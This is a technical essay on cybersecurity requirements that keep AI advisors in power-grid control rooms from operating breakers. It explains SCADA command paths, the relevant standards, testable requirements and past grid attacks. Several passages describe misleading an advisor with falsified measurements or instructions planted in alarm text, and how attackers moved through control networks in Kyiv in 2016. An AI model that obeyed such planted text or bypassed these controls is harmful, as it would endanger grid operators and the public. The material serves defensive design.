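# Keeping an AI advisor from operating the power grid: cybersecurity requirements for control-room assistants

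## How a control room operates a circuit breaker, and where an AI advisor fits

An AI advisor in a power-grid control room is software built on a machine-learning model that informs the grid's operators or recommends actions to them, but has no authority to act itself. It might read live measurements, explain why forty alarms arrived in the same minute, or suggest opening a particular circuit breaker. The operator decides what to do and issues the command. Most security questions about such software concern whether this division of labour still holds if there is a bug, a stolen password or a falsified measurement. Answering them requires knowing how a command reaches a breaker.

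Interest in advisors comes from how much material operators have to absorb. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a May 2024 report from the U.S. National Renewable Energy Laboratory, puts the North American reliability standards alone at 1,926 pages, before any regional or company procedures. Alarms are a bigger burden. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), the team's November report, estimates from the size of the network, not from alarm counts, that Texas transmission operators see about 1,000 alarms on an average day and may have faced more than 100,000 a day during the winter storm of February 2021. An operator in such a room typically watches eight monitors at the desk, plus the wall displays.

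### From the operator's click to the breaker and back

A circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt the current in a high-voltage circuit, including the surge that follows a short circuit. Opening it disconnects a line, a transformer or a generator. Protective relays, small computers in the substation that monitor current and voltage, trip (open) breakers when they detect a fault, without involving the control room. EE Power, an engineering publication, notes that these fast trips stay within the protection logic.

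The control room's business is the deliberate command, for example to take a line out of service for repair. A wrong one can do real harm, because the power that the line carried moves at once onto its neighbours and may overload them. Ahmad (2026), in *Supervisory Control*, follows such a command through a modern installation:

1. The operator selects the breaker on the operator display, or HMI (human-machine interface). The software checks that the breaker is controllable from the screen, that the operator's role carries the authority, that nobody has blocked the breaker for maintenance or testing, and that no other console is operating it.
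2. A small window opens, and the operator confirms "open".
3. The workstation passes the request to the SCADA server. SCADA, short for supervisory control and data acquisition, is the system that collects field measurements and sends operator commands.
4. The server transmits the command over a communication link to a controller in the substation, usually a remote terminal unit (RTU).
5. The controller forwards it to the digital relay that serves this breaker. The relay may check interlocks, which are rules about the surrounding equipment, and then operates an output contact.
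6. The contact energises the breaker's opening mechanism, and the breaker opens.
7. The relay returns the new position to the SCADA server, which redraws the symbol on the display.

Older installations replace the digital relay with an output card and an auxiliary relay, but the order is the same.

The breaker's position comes back as two bits. In the convention Ahmad gives, 01 means on, 10 means off, and 00 and 11 are abnormal, so a broken wire tends to produce an abnormal code instead of a plausible wrong answer. Some other systems swap 01 and 10, so software that reads the raw bits with the wrong table will report every open breaker as closed. Engineers also set a time limit for the new status to come back.

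The operator never sees the breaker and relies on a message to tell whether it opened. That message reaches the display through the same kind of equipment that carried the command to the breaker.

According to EE Power, engineers commonly put interlocks in relays or bay controllers to test prerequisites such as the position of earthing switches. These interlocks stop commands that would be dangerous at the substation, but they don't check whether losing the line would overload another one 200 kilometres away.

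### Select-before-operate

Many systems split the command into two messages. *As-Build Equipment Installation/Commissioning*, a use case on the U.S. government's smart-grid site, describes the sequence. The operator selects the breaker on the display, the breaker's controller confirms the selection, and only then can the operator issue the close or trip command. The selection arms the device and locks out every other client (program connected to it) for a set period.

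IEC 61850, the international standard for communication in substations, sets precise conditions for the lock. *IEC 61850 Control Model*, from the documentation for the commercial SCADA product WinCC OA, describes how selecting a device reserves it until the command terminates or a time-out expires. The standard also permits direct control, which skips the selection and can't prevent conflicts when several clients write to the same device at once. With either method, "enhanced security" adds supervision of the result, and the device reports details if the operation fails.

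Select-before-operate gives an operator who clicks the wrong symbol a second chance to notice, and it prevents two consoles from controlling the same breaker at once. It offers little protection against a program that already has a valid connection, because the program can send both the select and operate messages.

The standard includes a field for the originator of a command, with separate codes for remote control by a person (3) and automatic remote control (6). But the sending software fills in this field from a configuration setting and one bit of the command. The field helps investigators who read the logs afterwards, but it is weak proof that a person issued the command.

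### SCADA, the energy management system and the Purdue levels

All the equipment in this sequence is operational technology (OT), meaning the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the U.S. standards institute, defines the term broadly enough to cover building ventilation and door locks as well as the grid. In the guide's description of SCADA, a control server polls RTUs spread over a wide area at fixed intervals, for instance every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them commands and new set points. Choi and colleagues give an update interval of 4 to 10 seconds for grid control rooms.

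Raw SCADA data are incomplete and unreliable because some meters fail, some drift, and many places have none. The energy management system (EMS), the control-centre software that analyses the grid as a whole, compensates with state estimation, which calculates the most likely condition of the grid from redundant, noisy measurements. This works because the measurements overlap. Power flowing into a substation must flow out again or supply load there, and the flow at one end of a line must match the flow at the other end, less losses. The program finds the set of voltages that best fits all the readings together with the map of what connects to what, and can then use those voltages to calculate flows that nobody measured.

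In an example from the November report, a line shows a flow of 58 megawatts while both breakers connecting it are shown as open. These readings can't both be true. The model may be out of date and a breaker closed, or the flow reading may be false. Choi and colleagues report that state estimation in transmission control rooms typically runs within 60 seconds and solves about 99.9% of cases. Its output feeds a power-flow calculation and then contingency analysis, which tests what would happen if a given line or generator failed, so an early error carries through to both.

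Engineers usually draw these systems as a stack of numbered levels called the Purdue model. Lower-numbered levels are closer to the physical equipment.

| Purdue level | Typical contents in a grid |
|---|---|
| 0 | Breakers, transformers, sensors |
| 1 | Protective relays, RTUs and other substation controllers |
| 2 | SCADA servers and operator displays |
| 3 | Site-wide operations systems: data archives, often the EMS |
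| 3.5 | A buffer network between OT and the office, or "demilitarised zone" |
| 4 and 5 | Business systems, office network, connections to the internet |

The model comes from factories and fits a grid loosely. Industrial Cyber's *Adapting NIST SP 800-82r3 to tackle complexity of cyber threats* cites a practitioner who treats levels 0 to 2 as field systems, but a utility's SCADA servers may be hundreds of kilometres from the field. The direction in which information moves matters more than the exact label. Measurements move up the levels and commands move down, and an advisor needs the measurements.

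### Where eGridGPT puts the advisor

The May 2024 report by Choi and colleagues is a useful reference because it contains a complete eleven-step workflow for an advisor. They called their work the first research to apply large language models to decision-making in the grid control room.

The operator types a question (step 1) while data stream in from SCADA, state estimation and contingency analysis (step 2). The model reads the question together with the data and drafts suggestions, which stay hidden for now (step 3). Steps 4 and 5 test the drafts in what the authors call a digital twin and what the rest of this discussion will call a network twin: a simulation of the present grid that predicts the effect of an action. The test is there because a language model can write a fluent recommendation that the physics of the grid rules out. (The authors call this testing "reinforcement learning",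 a term that normally means training a model by reward. What they describe is a check.)

In step 6 the operator assesses only the most viable options. In step 7 the operator can add complications, such as a failure of communication equipment, and the simulation runs again. The software records the outcomes (step 8) and screens them for harm to the grid (step 9). This screening should remove, for example, a proposal to disconnect critical lines that would cause a major outage. The operator then sees the suggestions that passed (step 10) and makes the final decision (step 11).

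A human makes the final decision, the authors explain, because eGridGPT is "not legally accountable or able to automatically implement suggestions". This is the right restriction, but the report doesn't show what enforces it. The proposed safeguards are open-source models that run on the utility's premises without public network access, restricted access to training data, audit logs, and compliance with existing cybersecurity standards. These are sensible, but a system with all of them could still have a working connection to the SCADA server.

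The gap is clearer in the November report, which adds an "orchestrator", a layer that links the model to other control-room software and writes small programs to run that software. If a simulation shows cascading outages, the orchestrator can write more code to run power-flow studies, to shift generation or "possibly to implement a switching operation". In context, Choi and colleagues probably mean a simulated operation. But once AI-written code runs beside the EMS, somebody has to make sure it cannot switch live equipment.

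eGridGPT in 2024 was a concept, and the authors use that word. Their one preliminary case study took place offline and had nothing to do with breakers. Control rooms and planning departments keep separate models of the same grid, often with different names for the same equipment, and matching the names takes regional staff several weeks. The team prompted Mistral 7B, a small open model, to do the matching, and it produced results within a minute. To check them, the team simulated one grid event twice, once from the converted planning model and once from the EMS model, and found very similar power flow on a major transmission path and very similar frequency at one point of the network. This is decent evidence that a language model can help with a tedious clerical job. It tells us nothing about live advice to an operator under pressure.

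### What was running by 2026

The laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, has since moved from the general concept towards a tool for alarms. *Co-Simulation Meets AI* (2025), the abstract of a talk from the laboratory, describes a fine-tuned model for use on the premises of a control room. Kroposki's slides, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, describe the alarm tool, SEA-IT (SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool). The operator asks it to check the alarms and run simulations. The tool returns findings and yes-or-no prompts to restart a communication link, re-run the power flow, or redispatch automatic generation control, the system that adjusts power plants to hold the grid's frequency.

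Those three prompts have very different consequences. Re-running a power flow changes nothing outside the computer, while redispatching generation changes the output of real generators. The tool is an advisor if pressing Y only records agreement and the operator then acts through the ordinary display, but if pressing Y starts the action, the tool is part of the control system, whatever it is called. This distinction is more pressing because Kroposki lists full automation of the network twin and the eGridGPT orchestrator as the next step.

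*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), a June 2026 presentation, shows the SEA-IT dashboard, which runs a model on local hardware and has Department of Energy funding. The presentation names no utility that uses the dashboard. It lists obstacles to adoption, including data too confidential to use for training, utilities' refusal to use cloud services, and the mismatch between a grid governed by physical laws and models that produce probabilities.

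The clearest production use of an AI advisor is in reviewing outage requests, a step before operators open breakers to carry out an approved outage. The California grid operator, California ISO, reviews more than 500 new requests from owners to take generators out of service and 200 to take transmission lines out of service every day across its western territory. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that a multi-agent assistant now live there analyses the next day's 500-plus requests in under eight minutes each night. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and keep final authority. Khuhro is a senior vice-president of OATI, the company that built the assistant. He gives results on speed and convenience, but not on how often the assistant misses a dangerous combination of outages, which would be more useful to know.

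Other projects were at an earlier stage or further from operations. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how the Texas grid operator already uses machine learning to forecast battery charge and large flexible loads, but lists language models that support operators in real time among potential uses. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) announced in July 2026 that it would develop and test operator-support tools with Amazon Web Services in its own operations centre, a research facility. Argonne National Laboratory has built GridMind, a "reasoning co-pilot" for operators that it presents as a step toward the future control room.

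GridGPT, without the "e", is the utility National Grid's internal platform for its employees and has no stated link to the laboratory's similarly named project. The Utility Analytics Week programme entry *Building a Utility-Native AI Platform with National Grid’s GridGPT* (2026) describes the platform's connections to engineering databases and operational systems.

None of these accounts names a utility whose operators take live advice on breakers from a language model. But utilities don't publicise everything they run, and one credible deployment report would quickly change my view.

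### Three requirements, and why one does not cover the others

An AI advisor must meet three requirements before a utility adds it to a control room. It must be unable to send control commands. It must resist attempts to mislead operators through what it reads and what it shows. Adding it must not raise the overall cyber risk of the control system. Official guidance is relevant to all three requirements, but the utility still has to turn that guidance into tests.

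The requirement about commands applies to command paths. A command path is any chain of connections, accounts, files or software functions through which the advisor's output can operate equipment. The obvious example is a direct connection to the SCADA server. A yes-or-no prompt whose answer triggers an action is also a command path, and agents that execute actions on their own have one by design.

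Suppose an engineer removes every path by which the advisor could send a command to a breaker. An attacker could still falsify a few measurements so that a heavily loaded line appears nearly idle. The advisor reads them and recommends opening the parallel line. The network twin predicts no trouble because it starts from the same false measurements. The operator agrees, selects the breaker and confirms. The command passes the authority check, the interlocks and select-before-operate because an operator with real authority issued it. The breaker opens, and the heavily loaded line now has to carry the power of both lines.

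An advisor that gives excellent advice and has no command path could still leave the utility worse off, because it brings a new server, new accounts, a new data feed and a supplier who ships updates. It may also hold a detailed model of the grid. Choi and colleagues warn in their November report that a compromise of such models and data could reveal which assets are vulnerable to physical attack. An attacker could get this information by copying the advisor's files, without sending a breaker command or deceiving an operator. But a good advisor might help operators notice an attack sooner, so a fair assessment would compare the same control room with and without it.

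### An invented control centre

The calculations use an invented control centre. It supervises 60 substations with 20,000 measured points between them, an average of about 333 per substation. Its SCADA system completes a full scan every 4 seconds, and the AI advisor runs on its own server.

The centre is small by industry standards; for comparison, the laboratory's 2019 model of the western North American grid contains 8,387 substations. Even so, scanning 20,000 points every 4 seconds produces 5,000 values a second. That is 432 million values a day from 21,600 scans, far more than any person could inspect. If state estimation takes the full 60 seconds, 15 new scans arrive during one run. The advisor may then use a breaker position that is 4 seconds old alongside an estimated power flow that is a minute old, and the two can disagree even without an attack.

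## Turning the rules into requirements that can be tested

A utility that wants to install an advisor must work from documents with very different legal force. In North America, the binding rules are the critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes and enforces. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The European Union has its AI Act and a cybersecurity code for electricity. IEC 62443, the international standard series for industrial control security, is binding only where a law or contract requires it. Government guidance is not binding, but it comes closest to describing an advisor.

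### What nine agencies advise

The main guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the U.S. cybersecurity agency, published it in December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Under its disclaimer, the document is voluntary and imposes no requirements.

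The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, meaning decisions about physical safety, because the models can produce plausible but false information. Some breaker operations are clearly safety decisions, since a repair crew's lives depend on whether a line is dead. The wording permits an advisor that only recommends, because it doesn't make the decision. But the reason for the warning still applies, because an operator can believe a false statement that a line is isolated and pass it on to the crew. A cautious utility would therefore never let the advisor be the only source of a fact on which someone's safety depends.

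The agencies prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out and the AI system has no persistent access to that network. The strictest version uses a one-way gateway, whose hardware carries nothing back. In its press release on the guidance, NSA (2025) recommends pushing data to a separate AI system "where appropriate". The guidance places language models mostly at Purdue levels 4 and 5, where they work on exported data, but it also lists AI support for operators' decisions at level 3.

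The agencies would limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They want logs to identify the AI separately from every ordinary user and machine account. If the advisor uses an operator's account to read a database, an investigator can't tell afterwards whether the advisor or the operator made a query. The agencies also advise utilities to set thresholds at which work returns to non-AI systems, and to plan how staff would bypass a failed AI system.

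The agencies recommend ideally integrating the tools that monitor an AI system into existing operator displays. This is convenient, but it could put new software in the same program that issues breaker commands. A utility can show the monitoring tools and operator displays at the same desk while running them in separate programs under separate accounts.

The guidance also includes a fictional maintenance project in which some requirements are easier to test than others. One caps data collection at 80% of network bandwidth, which an engineer can measure. Another requires erroneous alarms to be "rare", which engineers could interpret differently. The agencies advise comparing false positives with the base rate of true ones, and that comparison shows how to fix the requirement. Suppose an advisor in the invented control centre wrongly flags 0.1% of its 21,600 daily scans as suspicious, or about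 22 a day. If a real falsification happens once a year, operators see roughly 7,900 false warnings for each true one. A requirement should therefore limit the number of false warnings per shift, since even a small percentage of scans can produce many of them.

### How NERC classifies a system

The CIP standards apply according to what a system could do to the grid. Whether it contains a machine-learning model makes no difference. Under CIP-002, the standard on categorisation, a utility works through these steps:

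1. It identifies its BES Cyber Assets. BES stands for bulk electric system, roughly the transmission network at 100 kilovolts and above plus the larger power plants. A programmable device is a BES Cyber Asset if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the reliable operation of the grid depends on. A standby server doesn't exempt the main one, because the test ignores redundancy.
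2. It groups these assets into BES Cyber Systems.
3. It rates each system high, medium or low impact according to the facility that the system serves. The control centres with the widest responsibilities rate high.
4. It applies the other CIP standards at the strength that the rating requires.

The 15 minutes start when the device fails or misbehaves, regardless of how long an attacker has had access to it. In the earlier example, falsified measurements lead the advisor to recommend opening a line. If the operator takes five minutes to consider the advice and one to issue the command, the overload comes after about six minutes, well within the limit. An advisor that reviews tomorrow's outage requests is different because hours pass before anyone acts on its output.

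An advisor may meet the 15-minute test even when the operator is the one who opens the breaker. Alarm displays don't open breakers either, yet NERC's guidance with CIP-002-5.1a counts alarms and contingency analysis among the functions that support reliable operation. The test also covers misuse as well as failure. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a suppliers' working group hosted by the International Society of Automation, gives a hypothetical example in which an operator follows an AI assistant's advice on charging limits for electric vehicles and the overloaded feeder disconnects. Still, the definition doesn't say how to treat a human decision between the advice and the action, so a utility whose procedures require a long independent check could argue for a lower classification. It is safer to treat live switching advice as meeting the test and to record the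 reasoning for the auditor.

A server's impact rating also depends on its location. Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems* defines the electronic security perimeter as the logical border around the network of devices that make up a BES Cyber System. An ordinary networked server inside the perimeter becomes at least a Protected Cyber Asset and takes the highest impact rating there. Moving the server outside removes this inherited rating but doesn't change the harm that bad advice could do within 15 minutes.

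| Advisor's job | Server inside the perimeter | Server outside the perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Live switching advice | BES Cyber Asset, with the control centre's rating | Still a BES Cyber Asset on the cautious reading, so it needs a perimeter of its own |
| Review of tomorrow's outages | Protected Cyber Asset, with the highest rating inside | Probably outside the CIP-002 categories, but information rules may apply |

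The information rules cover material that would help an attacker, such as network addresses combined with security settings. An advisor can hold a lot of this material even if it never receives a live measurement.

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* ties limits on autonomy to these same ratings. For high- and medium-impact systems, the suppliers would let generative AI guide the operator but leave the decision to a human "command broker". They would let it take limited actions alone only for low-impact systems. They accept autonomous behaviour from other machine learning even at the highest level, because they regard it as deterministic and therefore testable. This relies too heavily on determinism, which makes a model's mistakes repeatable and so helps the tester, but does not remove them. The briefing is not binding and is not an official position of the society.

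### Which versions apply in late 2026

Auditors judge a utility against numbered versions of the standards. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, the audits for the year to September 2026 still used CIP-002-5.1a. FERC has approved a successor, CIP-002-8, with a new definition of "control center". T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid* lists it alongside 11 standards revised to allow virtualization (running several virtual machines on shared hardware) and CIP-003-11, which adds password protection and intrusion detection for low-impact systems. Each approved version becomes enforceable only on its own implementation date, so a utility that orders an advisor now for service in 2028 should specify both the version in force and the next one.

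CIP-015 will matter most for proving what an advisor does on the network. It requires utilities to monitor traffic between machines inside the security perimeter as well as traffic that crosses it. FERC approved the first version in Order No. 907, which took effect on 2 September 2025 (Federal Register, *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1*, 2025). The standard covers all high-impact systems, and medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach through a routable connection (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity*, 2025). Utilities that have neither are exempt (NERC, *CIP-015-1*).

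The monitoring requirements take effect on 1 October 2028, according to Brooks' *NERC CIP-015-1 Is Approved*, and Inside Privacy adds that many utilities get two further years. FERC has since approved CIP-015-2. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* lists the supporting systems it covers, including firewalls, authentication gateways, door-access servers and virtualization platforms. An advisor often needs this kind of equipment. A utility has good reason to start monitoring before the deadline, because a recording of all internal traffic is the best available evidence that the advisor has never contacted the SCADA server.

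### What FERC and NERC have done about AI

None of these standards has a category for AI, but auditors have started to examine its use. In October, FERC announced its staff's lessons from the 2026 audits. According to Ampyx Cyber, the auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in CIP-networked environments. Most utilities controlled these tools, but they managed the tools' access differently. The auditors applied CIP-004-7, whose requirements R4 to R6 cover granting access, revoking it, and access to sensitive system information.

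Each answer must respect the permissions of the person asking as well as those of the advisor, and the utility can test this. Otherwise, an employee without clearance for a substation's network settings could get them by asking the advisor, without opening the restricted file.

Staff reports have limited authority. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), the previous year's edition, states that its contents don't bind the Commission. According to Troutman Energy Report's summary, *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025), that year's lessons included due diligence on third parties. This matters for an advisor that depends on a model supplier.

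CIP-010 requires a utility to keep a baseline of installed software, open ports and security patches, and to authorise changes to it. But Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* notes that a supplier's model update can change how a tool behaves without changing that baseline. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* raises the question of which updates should reopen an access approval or a categorisation. For an advisor, the sensible trigger is any change to the model, its standing instructions, its tools or its data sources.

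Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026) describes FERC's first compliance guidance on AI, from November 2026, as advice to energy traders, chiefly on market manipulation. The guidance contains no rules for control rooms, but its principle that a company can't blame the AI for a breach would be sound there too.

NERC's fullest statement on AI in operations, its April 2024 *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* to the Department of Energy, is older and mostly enthusiastic. NERC supports AI for state estimation, voltage control, restoration after outages and much else, though it calls this view preliminary and discloses in a footnote that some of the material behind the list was AI-generated. It mentions a possible need for stronger cybersecurity without developing the point. NERC also expects AI to let less experienced operators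 do the work of senior ones, while CISA and its partners warn that reliance on AI erodes manual skills. Both could turn out right, which would be a bad combination because inexperienced operators are the least able to recognise bad advice.

CIP-004-7 and its companion CIP-011-3 allow utilities to keep sensitive system information with a cloud provider if they control access to it. Running a BES Cyber System in the cloud is much harder to reconcile with the CIP standards, which were written for equipment that the utility controls. NERC opened a project on third-party cloud services in 2023, but none of the approvals described above resolves this difficulty. An advisor for live switching should therefore run on the utility's own premises for now.

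### What European law would ask

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on certain "high-risk" uses of AI. Annex III lists these uses, which include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating electricity supply. A safety component performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. The Act's recitals narrow the definition to systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, and exclude components used only for cybersecurity.

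Whether a pure advisor falls under the category depends on its intended purpose. Its lack of a command path helps with the risk assessment but doesn't decide the classification. Software that recommends switching to relieve an overloaded line plausibly falls under the category, since its failure could damage equipment, while software that summarises outage requests for a planner probably doesn't. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that only prepare an assessment or don't materially influence a decision, but a supplier would struggle to argue that a recommendation to open a breaker isn't meant to influence the operator. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document why it applies.

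For a high-risk advisor, the supplier would need risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, and protection against manipulated inputs. It would also have to design the advisor for human oversight, taking into account that people tend to trust automated output too much. The utility would have to assign competent overseers and keep the logs for at least six months. A utility that builds its own advisor takes on the supplier's duties as well. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses. For AI built into products that already fall under EU product-safety law, the date is 2 August 2028.

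The EU's network code on electricity cybersecurity, Delegated Regulation 2024/1366, has been in force since June 2024 and works more like the CIP standards. It identifies "high-impact" and "critical-impact" organisations by how much a cyberattack on them could disturb cross-border electricity flows. Those organisations assess their risks in recurring cycles, draw perimeters around their important assets and apply minimum or advanced controls inside them. An advisor that supports a critical process would be inside the perimeter whether or not it can send commands. It could therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category and still have to meet the electricity code.

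### Zones, conduits and security levels

IEC 62443 helps turn these broad duties into a design. An engineer divides the installation into zones (groups of equipment with the same security needs) and conduits (the communication channels between zones). The hypothetical control centre might put its SCADA servers and operator displays in one zone and the advisor in another. The conduit between them carries measurements from the SCADA zone to the advisor's zone, and any other traffic is a fault.

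Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4, according to the attacker it must withstand:

- Level 1 covers accidents and casual misuse.
- Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means and general skills.
- Level 3 covers sophisticated attacks by people who know industrial control systems and have moderate resources.
- Level 4 covers the same kind of attack with extensive resources and strong motivation.

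The target can differ across seven groups of requirements: user identification, control of use, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to events, and availability. An engineer might set the advisor's zone at (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1) in that order. Operators must be able to work without the advisor, so its availability matters less than its integrity and is set at 1. The standard distinguishes this target from the level a product is capable of and the level the finished installation achieves. A supplier's certificate shows the capability, but only an on-site inspection can establish the achieved level, since a capable firewall with a bad rule still lets unwanted traffic through.

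These levels were designed to counter conventional attacks. Strong authentication won't stop an advisor from using a false measurement that arrives through the proper conduit, so a utility needs additional requirements for misleading inputs.

### A wording that an inspector can check

An inspector could do little to check the requirement "The AI shall not control breakers" except ask the supplier whether it is true. "The AI" might mean the model alone, or also the surrounding software that writes and runs code. It is also unclear whether giving the operator a Yes button counts as "control". And because the rule mentions only breakers, it doesn't cover generator set points or protective relay settings.

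A better requirement names the equipment and the observation that would settle the matter:

No program on the advisor's server can open a network connection to the SCADA server, the EMS, an operator display or a substation controller. To test this, an inspector with administrator rights on the advisor's server tries to connect to each of them on every port. The test passes if a recorder on the control network detects no traffic from these attempts.

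The inspector needs administrator rights because an attacker might obtain them. The requirement has to hold even when the advisor's software has failed completely, so instructions to the model don't count as evidence that it is met. The requirement applies to only one kind of command path, so separate requirements below cover accounts and screen functions.

The numbers are examples for the invented control centre, where 12 seconds is three SCADA scans and 120 seconds is two runs of state estimation. A real utility would set its own limits before seeing the supplier's test results.

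| | Requirement | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No program on the advisor's server can open a connection to the SCADA server, the EMS, an operator display or a substation controller. | A compromised advisor must have no network route for commands. | Connection attempts on every port, with no traffic recorded on the control network |
| 2 | No password, key or certificate on the advisor's server works on any system that can issue commands. | Stolen credentials could otherwise open a second route. | Comparison of account lists, plus failed logins with every credential found |
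| 3 | No button, prompt or file from the advisor starts an action in the control system. The operator selects the breaker afresh on the ordinary display. | A Yes button can turn advice into a command. | A tester uses every function while a recorder on a test SCADA system registers no command |
| 4 | The advisor shows the source and age of each measurement it relies on. It withholds switching advice if a SCADA value is older than 12 seconds or a state estimate older than 120 seconds. | Old data can make a dangerous action look safe. | A tester freezes each feed, and the advice stops within the limit |
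| 5 | In every case of an agreed set of falsified measurements, the advisor withholds switching advice or identifies the doubtful reading. | An authorised operator can carry out an attacker's plan in good faith. | Results for each case, including cases the supplier hasn't seen |
| 6 | Text in alarms, documents or messages cannot give the advisor a new tool, data source or recipient. | The model may treat text it reads as an instruction. | Planted instructions, followed by a log with no call outside the approved list |
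| 7 | The advisor acts under its own identity and returns only information that the person asking may see. | CISA wants separate AI identities in logs, and FERC's auditors examine access through AI tools. | Full reconstruction of 50 sampled answers, plus restricted questions from a user without clearance |
| 8 | Operators can switch the advisor off within one minute and continue all their duties. | Staff need a practised way to work without AI. | An unannounced shutdown during a simulator shift |
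| 9 | Nobody can change the model, its instructions, tools or data sources without the utility's recorded approval. | An update can change behaviour without changing the CIP-010 baseline. | Digital fingerprints of the installed files match the approved record, and an unapproved update fails |
| 10 | Before each release, a named manager signs a comparison of the control room's cyber risk with and without the advisor, and rejects the release if the risk is higher. | An advisor with no command path still adds accounts, suppliers and sensitive data. | The signed comparison, which an independent reviewer checks against the installed equipment |

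## Tracing every route from the advisor to a breaker

The first requirement forbids any network connection from the advisor's server to the control system, and an inspector can test this directly. But a command can also reach the control system through several other machines. In December 2025, attackers who started from a wind farm stopped a steam turbine at a Polish heat-and-power plant, although nobody had planned a connection between the two sites. An engineer who wants to show that an advisor can't operate a breaker therefore has to look for unintended connections.

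### A procedure for finding command paths

The engineer starts at the advisor and works outwards:

1. List every output of the advisor's server, including screen text, files, database entries, e-mails, log messages, backups and requests for data. Include anything that an intruder with administrator rights could send, even if the advisor's own software never sends it.
2. For each output, list every system and person that reads it. A recording of network traffic helps, because design documents usually list only the intended readers.
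3. For each reader, write down what it does with the output in normal work, and which other machines an intruder could reach after taking control of it.
4. Treat whatever the reader can send or change as a new output, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Stop only at equipment or at a proven dead end.

The advisor's server sends requests for data to a database that may be able to run programs or log in to other machines. Engineers can easily miss these requests because they think of them as inputs.

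A proven dead end is a reader that can't pass anything on, for a reason an inspector has tested. A log server might qualify if it has no outgoing connections and holds no passwords for other machines. A written policy or a "read-only" setting isn't a sufficient reason. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert about the 2015 attack, advises utilities to enforce "monitoring only" access with data diodes (one-way gateways) rather than software permissions. An intruder with administrator rights can change a permission but not the hardware.

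The number of possible chains grows quickly. If the advisor has 6 outputs with 3 readers each, and each reader passes something to 3 more, there are 54 chains. But many chains run through the same few machines, and the engineer has to examine each machine only once, so the work grows with the number of machines and connections. That is manageable for a single control centre.

The engineer then traces backwards from the breaker to catch anything the first trace missed. They list every system that can command the breaker, then every system that can log in to those or change their data, and so on. Any machine that appears in both traces is on a route from the advisor to the breaker. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how analysts at Poland's computer emergency response team also worked backwards, from the stopped turbine to the wind farm.

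Removing a route is often the best way to deal with it. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity sector's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS, recommends asking why each trusted connection exists. If the need for a connection doesn't outweigh its risk, the utility should remove it.

Attackers have found such routes in working energy systems, in Ukraine in 2015, 2016 and 2022 and in Poland in 2025. None of the attackers needed an AI advisor. The four cases show how intruders who already had a foothold went on to operate or disable equipment, which helps an engineer decide what to trace first. They don't show how likely an attack through an advisor is, and they include only attacks that became public. For AI software itself, the official evidence is a warning from CISA and its partners, who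 list compromise of the OT network among the possible results of manipulating AI models and the software around them.

### Direct messages and programming interfaces

The shortest route is a message in a protocol that the substation controllers use. A program that can reach a controller over the network, and has the protocol and the breaker's address, may be able to open the breaker without going through the SCADA server. E-ISAC and SANS's *Modular ICS Malware* (2017) identifies three places from which such a program could work: the control centre, the communication network, and the substation. A firewall around the SCADA server does not stop a program working from the communication network or the substation.

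Attackers appear to have used this route in Kyiv on 17 December 2016, with malware known as CRASHOVERRIDE or Industroyer. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an attack on a single transmission substation that cut power to an unspecified number of customers. Slowik's *Anatomy of an attack* (2018) calls the blackout relatively brief.

The logs and forensic data Slowik had from the intrusion show that the malware came late in the attack. The attackers first entered a machine in the control network that was also connected to the office network. They then moved to three database servers of a type that can store the history of an industrial process. A script tried one administrator password on more than 100 named machines. After several days of this, the attackers distributed the malware using stolen passwords and ordinary system commands.

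The database servers matter because an advisor needs a similar source of data. A historian, the database that archives measurements, is an obvious choice, but it often connects to much of the control network. If the advisor queries it directly, an intruder on the advisor's server starts one step away from the position the Kyiv attackers used.

In 2017, E-ISAC and SANS rated the malware's role in the outage only "possibly true" because the Ukrainian transmission company hadn't confirmed finding it. Slowik's logs make the case much stronger. In a 2021 update to CISA's *CrashOverride Malware* (2017), the U.S. government attributes the attack to Russian state actors. According to a later analysis by Dragos, the attackers also tried and failed to disable protective relays.

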